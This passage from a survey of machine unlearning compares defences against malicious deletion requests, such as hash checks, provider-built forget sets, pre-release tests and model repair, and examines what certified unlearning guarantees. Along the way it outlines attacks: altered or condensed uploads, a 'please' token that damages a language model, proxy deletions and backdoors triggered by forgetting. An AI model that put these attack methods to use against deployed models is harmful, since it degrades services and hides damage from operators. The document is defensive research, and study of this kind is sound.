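A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image produces a completely different code. Hu and colleagues describe how their server could use hashes to check uploads without holding any training data. The developer hashes every training sample and sends the codes to the server, which refuses any upload whose code is not on the list. This would block all the blended, pushed and optimised images. At 32 bytes each, the codes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take up 1.6 megabytes, about a hundredth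 of the space the uncompressed images need.

Checking deletion requests against a list of training-data hashes would also reject many honest copies. If a user's software has converted a photograph from PNG to JPEG, or a network service has re-encoded it on the way, the picture looks the same but has a new hash. The server then refuses a valid request, which carries legal risk. Hu and colleagues also argue that the list leaks information. Someone at the hosting company who has a person's photograph could hash it and learn whether that person is in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with one disease, a match would reveal the person's diagnosis.

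Ma and colleagues disagree. In their setting, the company that runs the model asks the developer for a table of hashes of the training data before taking the model over. They point out that comparing deletion requests with this table is enough to defeat Hu and colleagues' attack, even if the company stores none of the data itself.

Both groups argue from how hashes work, and neither ran an experiment. Ma and colleagues are right about security, since an exact check rejects any data an attacker has altered. The leak seems narrower than Hu and colleagues suggest, at least for photographs, because a match confirms only that one exact file is in the data, and the person checking must already have that file. The leak is more serious for short records, such as a row of yes-or-no answers, because anyone with the table of hashes could hash every possible row and look for matches. Adding a secret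 key to the hash would prevent this if only the developer held the key, but the developer would then have to take part in every check. The wrongful refusals are harder to avoid, because a provider can ask for the original file, but a person who has only a compressed copy can't supply it.

### Allowing for honest differences

To accept recompressed copies, a provider could refuse only uploads that are too far from every stored sample. Huang and colleagues tested six measures of distance on a request of 100 CIFAR-10 images. Four were perceptual hashes, codes designed to change little when the picture changes little. Average hashing, for example, shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and records which cells are brighter than average. The fifth measure, LPIPS, compares embeddings from a trained image network, and the sixth is the distance between pixel values. The pixel comparison requires the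 provider to keep the images, while the others need only the hashes or embeddings.

To represent honest requests, Huang and colleagues saved the original images as JPEG files at several quality settings. JPEG always discards some detail, and it discards more at lower settings. They compared these files with altered images, some with a cap on the size of the changes and some without.

They scored each measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered image lies further from the stored original than a randomly chosen honest copy does:

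$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(d_{\text{altered}} > d_{\text{honest}})$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Without a cap on the changes, most of the scores exceeded 0.7, which is weak for a security check. If the distances for honest and altered files followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.7 that refused 5% of honest files would catch only about 18% of altered ones.

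With the cap, scores often fell well below 0.5, meaning the altered images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were. LPIPS, which had been highly effective against uncapped changes, became the weakest of the six. The cap made the attack only slightly less effective. No threshold solves this, because any limit loose enough to admit the JPEG copies also admits most of the altered images. Refusing the closest files instead would exclude perfect copies, and an attacker could evade that rule by compressing the images slightly.

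Huang and colleagues expect loose matching to stop requests that start from random pixels or unrelated photographs, though they did not test this. Pushed images would probably pass because they are so similar to their originals. Perceptual hashes and embeddings also leak more information than exact hashes, because someone with only a similar copy of a photograph can use them to look for a match.

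### Judging a request by its effect on the model

Membership inference estimates whether a model was trained on a particular sample, based on the tendency of models to be more confident on their training data. A server could use it to check an upload without storing anything about the data. Hu and colleagues did not test this approach. They rejected it because training an inference model takes a lot of computation and the results are often inaccurate. It works worst on models that generalise well, which are the ones a provider most wants to protect, because they respond to new images much as they do to training images.

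A check that takes less computation is to refuse to delete samples that the model fits badly, since these produce large gradients and do much of the damage. But an unusual selection of data doesn't prove malice, because honest users may have good reasons to withdraw such samples. Cianfarani and Cohen model several kinds of requester with different motives. One asks first for the deletion of the samples with the highest loss. Another worries that an attacker could detect their data's influence on the model, and starts with the samples that a membership inference attack most confidently identifies as training data.

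Hu and colleagues also doubt that general anomaly detection would work, because the server has no training data resembling what users submit. A server can instead look for anomalies in the updates. In federated learning, Chen and colleagues treat any gradient update above the upper quartile as malicious and multiply it by a fixed factor, 0.1 or 0.5 in their experiments. This limits the harm from a very large update, whether the client altered the data or not. But a quarter of updates lie above the upper quartile even when every client is honest, so some honest clients would get only a tenth or half of the deletion they asked for. They would probably include people whose data have unusual features.

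Screening data before training does not solve the problem of people contributing data in order to withdraw it later. Ma and colleagues found that four detectors missed all of their condensed images. They also tried an active detector, which trains a model on randomised labels to expose poisoned data. It found every sample from the backdoor attacks they tested but none of the condensed images.

The researchers suggest monitoring the deletion itself. Their condensed images take more computation to unlearn than ordinary images, so the system could alert an administrator when the computation needed to unlearn a sample, or the change in its loss, is far above normal. This remains a proposal. A person would also have to interpret each alert, because a rare but legitimate photograph may also take more computation to unlearn.

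### Using the provider's own copy

A provider can use an upload only to find the matching training record, instead of deciding whether the upload is close enough to the original. In the protocol that Huang and colleagues propose, the provider searches its stored training images for the closest match and unlearns the stored image. An attacker's changes to the pixels then never reach the model, and a recompressed copy works as well as the original.

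The provider has to keep the complete training set and make it searchable, which Hu and colleagues' server is meant to avoid. In their setup, the developer still has the data, so the server could forward each request to the developer, who would find the stored sample, compute the update and send it back. With gradient ascent, this would take far less computation than retraining, but the service would permanently depend on the developer.

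A search for the nearest stored image always returns a match, even when the upload is unrelated to the training data. Someone who submitted any photograph of a truck could therefore cause the provider to delete another person's truck image. To prevent this, the provider would need to reject matches beyond a set distance and require proof that the requester supplied the stored image. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often the search finds the right image.

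A user could also submit only an identifier, such as a receipt number issued when they contributed the data. Ma and colleagues note that this stops attacks based on altered files, and that some earlier unlearning methods work from an index alone. Amnesiac unlearning, for example, doesn't require the image at deletion time, but the provider must have saved a parameter change as large as the model itself for each batch it may have to reverse. An identifier scheme also needs a register linking people to samples, which is itself sensitive.

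Neither scheme restricts which genuine samples a user can withdraw, so the harmful selections that Huang and colleagues found would still work, and so would Ma and colleagues' condensed images.

### Forget sets that the provider writes

A language-model provider often has no stored sample to retrieve, because the unwanted knowledge may come from many documents. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes a method called MAGE, in which the user only names a person or other entity, with a short description if the name is ambiguous. The provider then builds the forget set from what the model itself recalls:

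1. It asks the model about the entity ten times and extracts the names and titles in each answer. It keeps those that appear in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the test, and discards the rest as noise.
2. It repeats the process for each item it has kept, always asking about that item in connection with the original entity. The result is a network of associations, with stronger links between items that the model often mentions together.
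3. It follows random paths through the network, favouring the strong links, and has the model write a short statement about each connected pair. It turns these into questions whose answer is the entity, such as which singer released a particular song.
4. It builds a second set of questions about neighbouring entities, which some unlearning methods use to protect related knowledge.

The experiments tested how well Llama-2-7B-Chat could be made to forget eight famous people. The table compares MAGE with ELUDe, a forget set that another language model generated from Wikipedia pages. TriviaQA tests general knowledge. Higher scores mean the model retained more knowledge.

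| | The person to be forgotten | Related knowledge | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
| Gradient ascent, ELUDe | 0.570 | 0.654 | 0.323 |
| Gradient ascent, MAGE | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.296 |
| NPO, ELUDe | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.153 |
| NPO, MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |
| Gradient ascent with protective data, ELUDe | 0.504 | 0.581 | 0.282 |
| Gradient ascent with protective data, MAGE | 0.486 | 0.584 | 0.247 |

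MAGE removed slightly more knowledge of the person than the Wikipedia questions did, and it needed no outside data. But it didn't prevent collateral forgetting. Under NPO, knowledge of the person fell by 0.35, related knowledge fell by 0.29, and the model's TriviaQA score fell by more than half.

The provider's list can also be incomplete. When the paper checked MAGE's output against the original profiles of TOFU's invented authors, MAGE had recovered birthplaces, birth years, genres, awards and books, but missed gender and the parents' occupations. After gradient ascent with MAGE's questions, the model's answers about the author it should have forgotten still scored 0.45 on ROUGE, compared with 0.07 with the benchmark's own forget set. MAGE's smaller forget set did less harm elsewhere, with a utility score of 0.52 compared with 0.33.

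The results barely changed as the share of correct statements in the forget set varied from all to none. Kim and colleagues did measure damage from facts a model had never learned, but the model itself generates MAGE's false statements. It presumably assigns them fairly high probability, so unlearning them shouldn't produce the very large gradients that an unfamiliar fact does.

MAGE requires no training corpus, but it takes up to about 880 queries for a famous person and 140 for an obscure one, according to the paper. The user no longer has to upload private details, but the provider ends up with a written collection of everything the model associates with that person, true or false, which it would have to protect and then delete.

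The paper presents MAGE partly as a protection against abuse but does not test it against malicious requests. Its design should block attacks that scatter "please" through a forget set, pad it with invented facts or append an optimised string, because none of the user's text reaches the unlearning step. It would not stop a user from requesting the deletion of permitted entities to damage the model's knowledge of a related one, since that request consists only of names. The provider would also have to check that the requester has a right to have the named entity forgotten.

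### Limiting what one request can do

If a harmful request passes these checks, the provider can still limit how much it changes the model. *SAUL* (2026) sets a target for how much a language model should forget, and stops unlearning once the model reaches it. This reduces unnecessary damage, although too strict a target still causes over-forgetting, according to the paper. The method is not a defence against malicious requests, but if a provider applied such a target to each sample separately, the server would skip any fact the model had never learned, because that fact would already meet the target. A stopping rule offers no protection when all the damage happens in a single step, as in Huang and colleagues' attacks.

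Ha and colleagues limit the damage near a deleted class with a method called Spotter. It makes slightly altered copies of the deleted images and penalises the unlearned model if its answers on these copies differ from the original model's answers with the deleted class removed. They report better results than earlier methods on several image datasets, including one of faces. They designed Spotter for honest requests to remove a whole class, so it is unknown how well it works against an attacker. If an attacker uploaded altered images, Spotter would protect the area around images that the attacker had chosen.

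Batching deletion requests dilutes an attack only if the server averages the gradients. If the server adds them up, as in the first-order update, samples from honest users in the same batch leave the attacker's contribution unchanged. Under retraining, batching doesn't stop an informed attacker.

Rate limits would also work better against some attacks than others. A limit on queries would slow pushing, which can take hundreds of thousands of queries per image. It would not affect an attacker who optimises images on a substitute model or condenses a dataset on their own computer. A limit on deletions would help most with retraining, where the damage grows roughly with the amount of data removed. With gradient ascent, ten images can be enough to damage the model, and few providers could set a limit that low. None of these studies tested either kind of limit.

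### Testing the model before release

Hu and colleagues recommend that the provider monitor the model's performance while it is in use. Ma and colleagues suggest keeping a validation set and raising an alarm if accuracy drops after a deletion. It would be safer to run the deletion on a copy and release the copy only if it passes this check, so that customers never use a damaged model. No experiments support these proposals, although the largest attacks would be impossible to miss.

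Detecting smaller attacks requires narrower tests, such as measuring accuracy on each class, because a drop in one class may barely change overall accuracy. But more tests also produce more false alarms. If each class had a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm after an honest deletion, a model with 100 classes would produce about two per deletion. The provider could raise the alarm threshold, though it would then miss small losses, or repeat the measurement with more test images.

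Tests on images similar to the upload can detect damage within a class. They suit honest requests and pushed images, which mainly reduce accuracy on similar images. An attacker who optimises the request can target other kinds of image, so a provider needs both kinds of test. If it checked only images similar to the uploaded trucks, it might miss lower accuracy on cats.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) finds that unlearned language models can fail on ordinary general-knowledge questions that contain words from the forget set, and compares those words to backdoor triggers. A provider could therefore check its model by inserting frequent words from each forget set into questions the model should still answer. This would probably reveal the "please" attack without the provider having to guess the word in advance, but it is untested for that purpose.

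Some attacks leave accuracy unchanged. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) constructs requests that preserve the model's predicted labels but distort its uncertainty estimates. If a hospital sends uncertain cases to a doctor and lets the model handle the rest, a distorted estimate could be as harmful as a wrong label. To detect this, the provider would have to check whether the model's confidence still matches how often it is right. A camouflaged backdoor is even harder to find, because it may affect only a single image that the provider doesn't have.

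Li and colleagues measured how much such tests miss when a user deletes proxies to damage a related entity. Before unlearning, they compared the model's internal representations to list the protected entities that a request put at risk. Afterwards, they asked the unlearned LLaMA model about those entities and flagged any whose grade had fallen by at least 0.3 and was now 0.5 or lower. With one question per entity, 25% to 35% of those on the list went unflagged. With three questions, the share fell to 8% for medical terms, 5% for social groups and 18% for general facts. Some of the unflagged entities may not have been damaged, since the list only identified those at risk. But the large improvement from two extra questions shows that a single question is a poor test.

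If a test fails, the provider can restore the previous parameters. Storing them takes little space, about 45 megabytes for a ResNet-18 and 16 gigabytes for a language model with 8 billion parameters, at common levels of numerical precision. But the old model still contains the data people asked to remove. Restoring it protects accuracy but cancels the deletion, so the provider then has to process the request in some other way.

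If the failed deletion combined many requests, the provider also has to find the harmful one. It could divide the batch in half, unlearn each half on a separate copy of the model, and repeat the process with whichever half fails. Finding one harmful request among 128 would take seven rounds. This method would be less reliable if several requests were harmful only in combination.

### Repairing the damage

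Jasiorski and colleagues propose repairing, or "healing", the model after unlearning instead of rejecting the request. The provider sets aside part of its data before training. When someone withdraws a sample, the provider finds the most similar one in the set-aside data and trains the model on it. A provider with plenty of data could instead find a "twin" for each important sample in advance.

In their experiments, they trained on 70% of the data and kept 30% as spares. They deleted 25 images with Fisher or Influence Unlearning, then trained the damaged model further on the remaining data. In most settings they added 25 spares chosen using up to four measures of similarity, and in one they added none. The table gives the best result from these settings after one pass through the data and after a longer repair of two to five passes.

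| Test accuracy | Retrained | After unlearning | After one pass | After longer repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fisher | 98.9% | 84.4% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, Influence | 98.9% | 90.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Fisher | 91.0% | 66.8% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Influence | 91.0% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| AFHQ, Fisher | 99.4% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| AFHQ, Influence | 99.4% | 91.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
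| MNIST "worst 25 logits", Fisher | 98.7% | 78.2% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| MNIST "worst 25 logits", Influence | 98.7% | 11.7% | 74.7% | 87.7% |

The repair worked well in every case but the last, where the deletion had nearly destroyed the model. There is little evidence that the spares were responsible for the successful repairs. In the six ordinary cases, a setting with similar spares gave the best final accuracy four times, and training on the remaining data alone did so twice. But each case included three or four settings with spares and only one without, so settings with spares would have come first between four and five times out of six on average even if the spares had made no difference. For CIFAR-10, the spares added only 25 images to about 35,000.

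Jasiorski and colleagues compared similar spares with random ones on the "worst 25 logits" and got mixed results. Similar spares did better in three of the four tests, but in the hardest, the longer repair of the collapsed Influence model, random spares reached 92.7%, five points above the best result with similar ones. Most of the recovery seems to come from ordinary training on the retain set.

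Setting aside the spares may also lower accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model scored 95.3% when Jasiorski and colleagues trained it on the full dataset and 91.5% when they trained it on 70%. If the missing data caused that difference, setting aside the spares lowered accuracy more than many of the attacks it is meant to guard against. The longer repair took at least half as many passes as the original training. A provider with enough resources might prefer to retrain, which would also guarantee the deletion.

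The main objection to healing is that it may restore what the user wanted removed. Jasiorski and colleagues describe healing as a step towards reversing the changes made by unlearning, and acknowledge that some properties of the deleted sample return to the model through its replacement. They also mention using it when the data is removed only in appearance, to meet formal requirements. They measured accuracy but did not test whether the deleted images became recognisable as training data again.

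Two studies suggest that approximate unlearning often leaves much of the information in place, so repairing the model could bring it back. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) shows that fine-tuning an unlearned language model on harmless public information can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In image classifiers, Ha and colleagues restored a deleted class by replacing the classifier's parameters for that class with the average embedding of a few of its images.

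The objection is weaker for ordinary objects. A model retrained without one photograph of a deer would still recognise deer, and learning about deer from someone else's photograph doesn't violate the deletion request. The objection is stronger when the closest spare shows the same face or comes from the same series of pictures. A provider could exclude such spares and use membership inference on the deleted samples to check whether the repair had restored their influence on the model.

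Li and colleagues address the objection directly in their defence for language models, SAUP. When they train the model to recover a protected entity, they remove the part of the update that would also bring back the deleted ones:

$$g_V^{\perp} = g_V - \max\left(0,\frac{\langle g_V,g_U\rangle}{\|g_U\|^2}\right)g_U$$

Here $g_V$ is the gradient of the loss on the protected entities and $g_U$ is the gradient of the loss on the deleted ones. If the two point in similar directions, a normal repair step would improve the model's performance on both groups. After the subtraction, $g_V^{\perp}$ is at right angles to $g_U$, so a small step along it leaves the loss on the deleted entities almost unchanged. The method also pushes the internal representations of the two groups apart and continues gradient ascent on the deleted entities.

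They compared SAUP with a simpler repair. The simpler repair acts only on entities flagged by questioning the model, and it omits the subtraction and the separation of representations. The table shows the grades for LLaMA under NPO. Before unlearning, all groups scored between 0.79 and 0.85.

| | After unlearning | Simpler repair | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms, protected | 0.442 | 0.805 | 0.785 |
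| Medical terms, deleted | 0.463 | 0.702 | 0.620 |
| Social groups, protected | 0.314 | 0.705 | 0.751 |
| Social groups, deleted | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.460 |
| General facts, protected | 0.485 | 0.797 | 0.740 |
| General facts, deleted | 0.294 | 0.745 | 0.585 |

Both methods recovered most of the protected knowledge, but the simpler one undid much more of the deletion. On Qwen, SAUP changed the deleted entities' grades by only −0.05 to +0.08, although unlearning had removed less from that model. This is the most direct test of a defence against genuine deletion requests in a language model. The defence depends on the provider having already listed the right entities and prepared correct answers about them.

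*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* argues that no defence can fully prevent an attack whose deletion request contains only clean data. Repair also does little against camouflaged poisoning, because the retain set used for it still contains the poison.

### Safeguards by type of request

| Safeguard | Altered requests | Genuine-data requests | What the provider needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
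| Exact hashes | Blocks them, along with recompressed honest copies | No effect | A table of hashes | Argued from how hashes work |
| Approximate matching | Catches large changes, misses small ones | No effect | Hashes, embeddings or images | Tested by Huang and colleagues |
| Membership inference | Unclear | No effect | An inference model | Proposed |
| Scaling down large updates | Weakens them | May weaken them | The size of each update | Federated learning only |
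| Stored copy or identifier | Removes the alterations | User still chooses what to delete | The training set or saved updates, plus proof of ownership | Tested only for harmful selections |
| Provider-built forget set | Removes the user's text | Proxy requests still work | Up to hundreds of queries per request | Honest requests only |
| Batching and rate limits | Depends on the unlearning method | Slows large withdrawals | A queue and user accounts | Proposed |
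| Tests before release | Detect broad or class-wide damage | Same, but miss single-image backdoors | Labelled test data | Mostly proposed |
| Rollback | Restores accuracy, cancels the deletion | Same | The old parameters | Proposed |
| Healing | Probably repairs the damage | Repairs most damage, may revive deleted data | The retain set and spare samples | Tested by Jasiorski and colleagues on deletions of genuine data |
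| SAUP | Not tested | Repairs most damage from proxies, revives some deleted knowledge | A list of protected entities with correct answers | Tested by Li and colleagues |

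## What does a certificate of unlearning guarantee about accuracy?

Most of the safeguards so far are either checks that can miss an attack or proposals that nobody has tested. Certified unlearning comes with a mathematical proof that limits how much an unlearned model can differ from one retrained without the deleted data. On an honest request, a strong certificate therefore rules out most of the damage an imprecise method could do. The proof doesn't limit the accuracy a model loses because the data are gone, and it doesn't apply if the uploaded samples differ from the training data.

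### The definition

Guo and colleagues compare two ways of arriving at a model without the sample $z$. The provider can train on the whole training set $D$ with an algorithm $A$ and then apply a removal method $M$, or it can train on $D\setminus z$, which is $D$ without $z$. Both procedures involve chance, so each has a probability distribution over the models it might produce. The method performs $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified removal if

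$$P\big(M(A(D),D,z)\in G\big)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(A(D\setminus z)\in G\big)+\delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Both must hold for every training set $D$, every sample $z$ in it and every set of models $G$.

$G$ stands for any property an observer could look for in a model. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Guo and colleagues mostly use $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$. A property that 1% of retrained models have would then appear in 0.36% to 2.73% of unlearned models, so it is hard to tell from a single model whether it was retrained or unlearned. The form of the definition comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one record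 can change the distribution of an algorithm's output.

Unlearned parameters can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that the model was trained on a deleted sample. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training sample has a feature of its own, so that a feature's weight is zero unless the model trained on that sample. If a removal method left the weight tiny but not zero, the sample's presence could still be detected. They therefore add enough random noise to the training loss to hide the small error left by the Newton step they use to remove a sample. After each removal, they calculate an upper limit on that error and add it to a running total. When the total exceeds what the noise can hide, they retrain from scratch.

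*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar definition for requests to delete up to $m$ samples. Under this definition, the provider can add the noise when it unlearns instead of when it trains, so a model that never receives a deletion request loses no accuracy to noise.

### What follows for accuracy

$G$ can be any set of models, such as all those that score below 80% on a particular test. If retraining produces such a model 1% of the time, then with the settings above, certified removal produces one at most 2.73% of the time. The same reasoning applies to accuracy on a single class, or on the photographs most similar to the deleted ones, where collateral forgetting is usually worst. A certificate therefore limits damage relative to retraining if $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon=5$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 148, so the limit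 in this example would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

But the definition compares the unlearned model with whatever the training algorithm would have produced, however bad that is. An algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same useless classifier would satisfy it perfectly. In practice, the noise and the extra regularisation lower accuracy before anyone has asked for a deletion. Guo and colleagues tested this on a million training images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Supporting just over 10,000 removals without retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, but each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining.

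Part of this loss of accuracy arises because the definition is strict and protects against an observer who may know all of the remaining data. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) consider such an observer unrealistic and propose protecting only against someone who obtains the data the system has stored. Under their definition, a system that stores less data can unlearn more efficiently.

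### Deletion capacity

A retrained model can be inaccurate if someone has deleted the right samples. Sekhari and colleagues show this with a learner that estimates the average of numbers that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best estimate under squared error is 0.5. Suppose the training set has 600 numbers, 300 of them ones, and an attacker deletes 100 of the ones. The learner subtracts them and gets 200/500, or 0.4. Retraining would give exactly the same result, so $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, but the estimate is now wrong by 0.1.

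To account for this, they define the deletion capacity of a certified method as the largest number of samples it can remove before the expected loss on new data gets too high:

$$\max\Big\{m:\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{D_f\subseteq D,\;|D_f|\le m} F(\theta_u)-F^*\Big]\le 0.01\Big\}$$

$F(\theta_u)$ is the unlearned model's expected loss on new data, and $F^*$ is the lowest expected loss that any parameters could achieve. In the example, 100 deletions raise the loss by $0.1^2=0.01$, so the capacity is about a sixth of the data. The inner maximum covers the most harmful selection of genuine samples, so deletion capacity, unlike the certificate alone, limits the damage an attacker can do by choosing which of their samples to withdraw.

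Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some learning problems no certified method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data, even if it keeps the entire retain set. They also give a method with a guaranteed minimum capacity. It assumes that the training samples are independent draws from the same distribution as future inputs, that the loss is convex, and that neither the loss nor its curvature changes too abruptly as the parameters change. For a strongly convex loss, the method takes a Newton step and adds noise, and its excess loss is at most of the order of

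$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,ML^3m^2}{\lambda^3n^2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\;+\;\frac{4L^2m}{\lambda n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training samples, $d$ is the number of parameters, $L$ and $M$ limit how fast the loss and its curvature can change, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly convex the loss is. The first term comes from the noise that hides the imprecision of the step. The second comes from the missing data, and more precise unlearning would not remove it. Requiring the first term to stay below a constant and solving for $m$ gives a capacity of at least

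$$c\,\frac{n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{(d\ln(1/\delta))^{1/4}}$$

where $c$ depends on $L$, $M$ and $\lambda$.

The alternative is to train with differential privacy and ignore which samples the request contains, but the capacity then falls as $1/\sqrt d$ instead of $1/d^{1/4}$. With a million samples and 10,000 parameters, and leaving out the other factors, this reduces the capacity from 100,000 deletions to 10,000. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) settled exactly how many deletions the privacy-based methods can support. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) later showed that the capacity need not shrink at all as the number of parameters grows. It also measures capacity as the number of deletions possible within a given amount of computing time. By that measure, Sekhari and colleagues' method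 has zero capacity until the provider can perform roughly $nd^2+d^{2.38}$ operations.

Deletion capacity is the closest thing in this literature to an accuracy guarantee, but it is defined by average loss. The average rises by 0.01 whether the loss rises by 0.01 on every input or by 1 on one input in a hundred and not at all on the rest. A provider could therefore stay within its deletion capacity even if the model became useless for a small group.

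### Altered requests

Both definitions cover only samples that belong to the training set. In the conference version of their paper, Sekhari and colleagues illustrate their setting with a learner that trains on four pairs of numbers, deletes them, and keeps only the model and a short summary. A user who later wants the pair (4.0, 0.5) removed has to supply it. This setting closely resembles the server that Hu and colleagues describe, which also relies on the user's upload.

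Suppose the model is the average of the first number in each pair. Those numbers are 0, 2, 4 and 3, so the total is 9 and the average is 2.25. If the user honestly submits 4, the learner subtracts it from the total, divides by three and gets 1.67, exactly as retraining would. If the user submits 40 instead, the same calculation gives −10.33, which is lower than every number in the data. The proof for honest requests is still correct, but it doesn't cover this one. Huang and colleagues' theorem shows the same problem in a linear classifier, with much smaller alterations.

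Before relying on a certificate, a provider must therefore verify that the samples it is unlearning are in the training set.

### Are deep networks covered?

Hu and colleagues say their main unlearning method, the first-order update, gives certified removal. The update comes from Warnecke and colleagues. Their guarantee holds only if the developer has added noise to the training objective and the loss satisfies continuity assumptions. The loss must also be strongly convex, as it is for regularised logistic regression and support vector machines. They write that similar guarantees "cannot be realized" for models with non-convex losses, such as deep neural networks, and offer only experimental evidence for those models.

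The proof doesn't cover deep networks such as the VGG and ResNet models that Hu and colleagues attacked, even when the deletion request is honest. Their results therefore concern an uncertified use of the method and don't show that a valid certificate failed.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) later proposed certified unlearning for non-convex losses, but it is a separate method, so its guarantee doesn't extend to the first-order update. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by training only the last layer on users' data. In the LSUN test, a network trained on other images turned each photograph into an embedding, and the certified model was a linear classifier trained on those embeddings. The guarantee then covers everything the model learned from the users. If no suitable public data exist, the developer can train the lower layers with differential privacy and add the two guarantees together. On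 SVHN's house-number photographs, this approach reached 71.2% accuracy at $\varepsilon\approx0.1$, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%.

A server like the one in Hu and colleagues' study faces a further obstacle because its only training data is the samples in the request. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that for some learning methods the model and the forget set don't contain enough information to match retraining. Two different training sets can produce the same model but require very different models once the same samples are removed. For example, the sets {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 6} both have the median 5. If the median of two numbers is defined as the lower one, deleting the 5 changes the medians to 1 and 4. A server that had only the old median and the request to delete 5 couldn't determine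 which new median was right. Radić and colleagues conclude that a model built for this kind of unlearning may have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinary model does. Sekhari and colleagues' method similarly stores a Hessian so that it can delete data later.

### Requests that respond to the published model

Some guarantees also assume that people choose what to delete independently of the random choices the developer made during training. A published model's behaviour can reveal something about those choices. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) calls a sequence of requests adaptive if it depends on what the developer has published. Adaptive requests need not be malicious. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of security researchers who demonstrate a privacy attack on a minority group, whose members then ask for their data to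 be deleted.

Gupta and colleagues show how adaptive requests can defeat SISA, which is an exact method when requests are not adaptive. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of each of 300 samples. The developer randomly splits the 600 copies into three shards and trains a model on each shard. Each model memorises the labels of its own samples and gives a blank answer to anything else. The majority vote is right only if a sample's two copies landed in different shards, which happens for about 200 of the 300. A requester queries the service and has every correctly classified sample deleted. About 100 samples remain, each with both copies in a single shard, and the service misclassifies them all. If the developer had reshuffled the remaining data into new shards and retrained, the majority vote would have been right for about two thirds of it.

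The developer followed SISA's procedure exactly, and the requests contained only genuine data. The harm comes from keeping the original division into shards after the requester has learned something about it. Memorising models with duplicated data are artificial, but Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They published the models for all the shards, guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, and deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. If SISA had matched retraining, the models for those shards would have been the less accurate ones half of the time, but the actual frequency was significantly different. The test shows that the guarantee fails, but it was not designed to measure how much accuracy an attacker could destroy.

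Their remedy is to hide the random choices. They prove that a guarantee for non-adaptive requests carries over to adaptive ones if everything the provider publishes is differentially private with respect to the randomness used in training. For example, the provider could add noise to the majority vote and retrain after answering a set number of queries. They acknowledge that the bounds in their theorem are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments, however, adding a modest amount of noise during training stopped the attack, with a modest loss of accuracy.

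Methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after the request arrives, don't have this problem. Gupta and colleagues count Guo and colleagues' method among these, which seems doubtful. Guo and colleagues draw their noise before training, and someone who knew the data and the published parameters could work out the noise.

Forbidding people to respond to a published model would be a poor solution. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a company that collects all its deletion requests, unlearns the requested data in one batch and publishes a final model. That model reveals personal information about Bob, one of the company's users, who can no longer do anything about it.

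### Making certified unlearning slow

Guo and colleagues' method maintains its guarantee by retraining whenever the accumulated error gets too large. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this to waste the provider's computing time. The attacker contributes correctly labelled training samples, slightly altered so that removing each one requires a large update, and later withdraws them one at a time. These updates use up the error allowance quickly and force the provider to retrain.

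The table shows how many deletions the provider could handle before it had to retrain. The models are logistic regressions. Binary-MNIST contains only the digits 3 and 8, and HAR consists of readings from motion sensors.

| Dataset | Deletions before retraining, ordinary data | Deletions before retraining, attack | Accuracy before any deletion, ordinary data | Accuracy before any deletion, attack |
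|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Binary-MNIST | 132 | 8.15 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| HAR | 42.2 | 8.95 | 83.8% | 83.6% |

A quick update with this method takes roughly a thousandth as long as retraining. At that ratio, the attack on Binary-MNIST makes the average deletion take about 13 times as long. With less noise and weaker regularisation, the first malicious request triggered retraining. The attacker doesn't need the provider's data or parameters. On MNIST and Binary-MNIST, samples prepared with similar data from elsewhere worked about as well.

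Monitoring accuracy would not reveal this attack, and neither would checking the samples against the training data, because the developer did train on them. Both this attack and over-unlearning depend on samples whose removal requires a large update. An uncertified method applies that update to the model, which can damage it. Here the provider retrains instead, so the attack wastes computing time but does not reduce accuracy.

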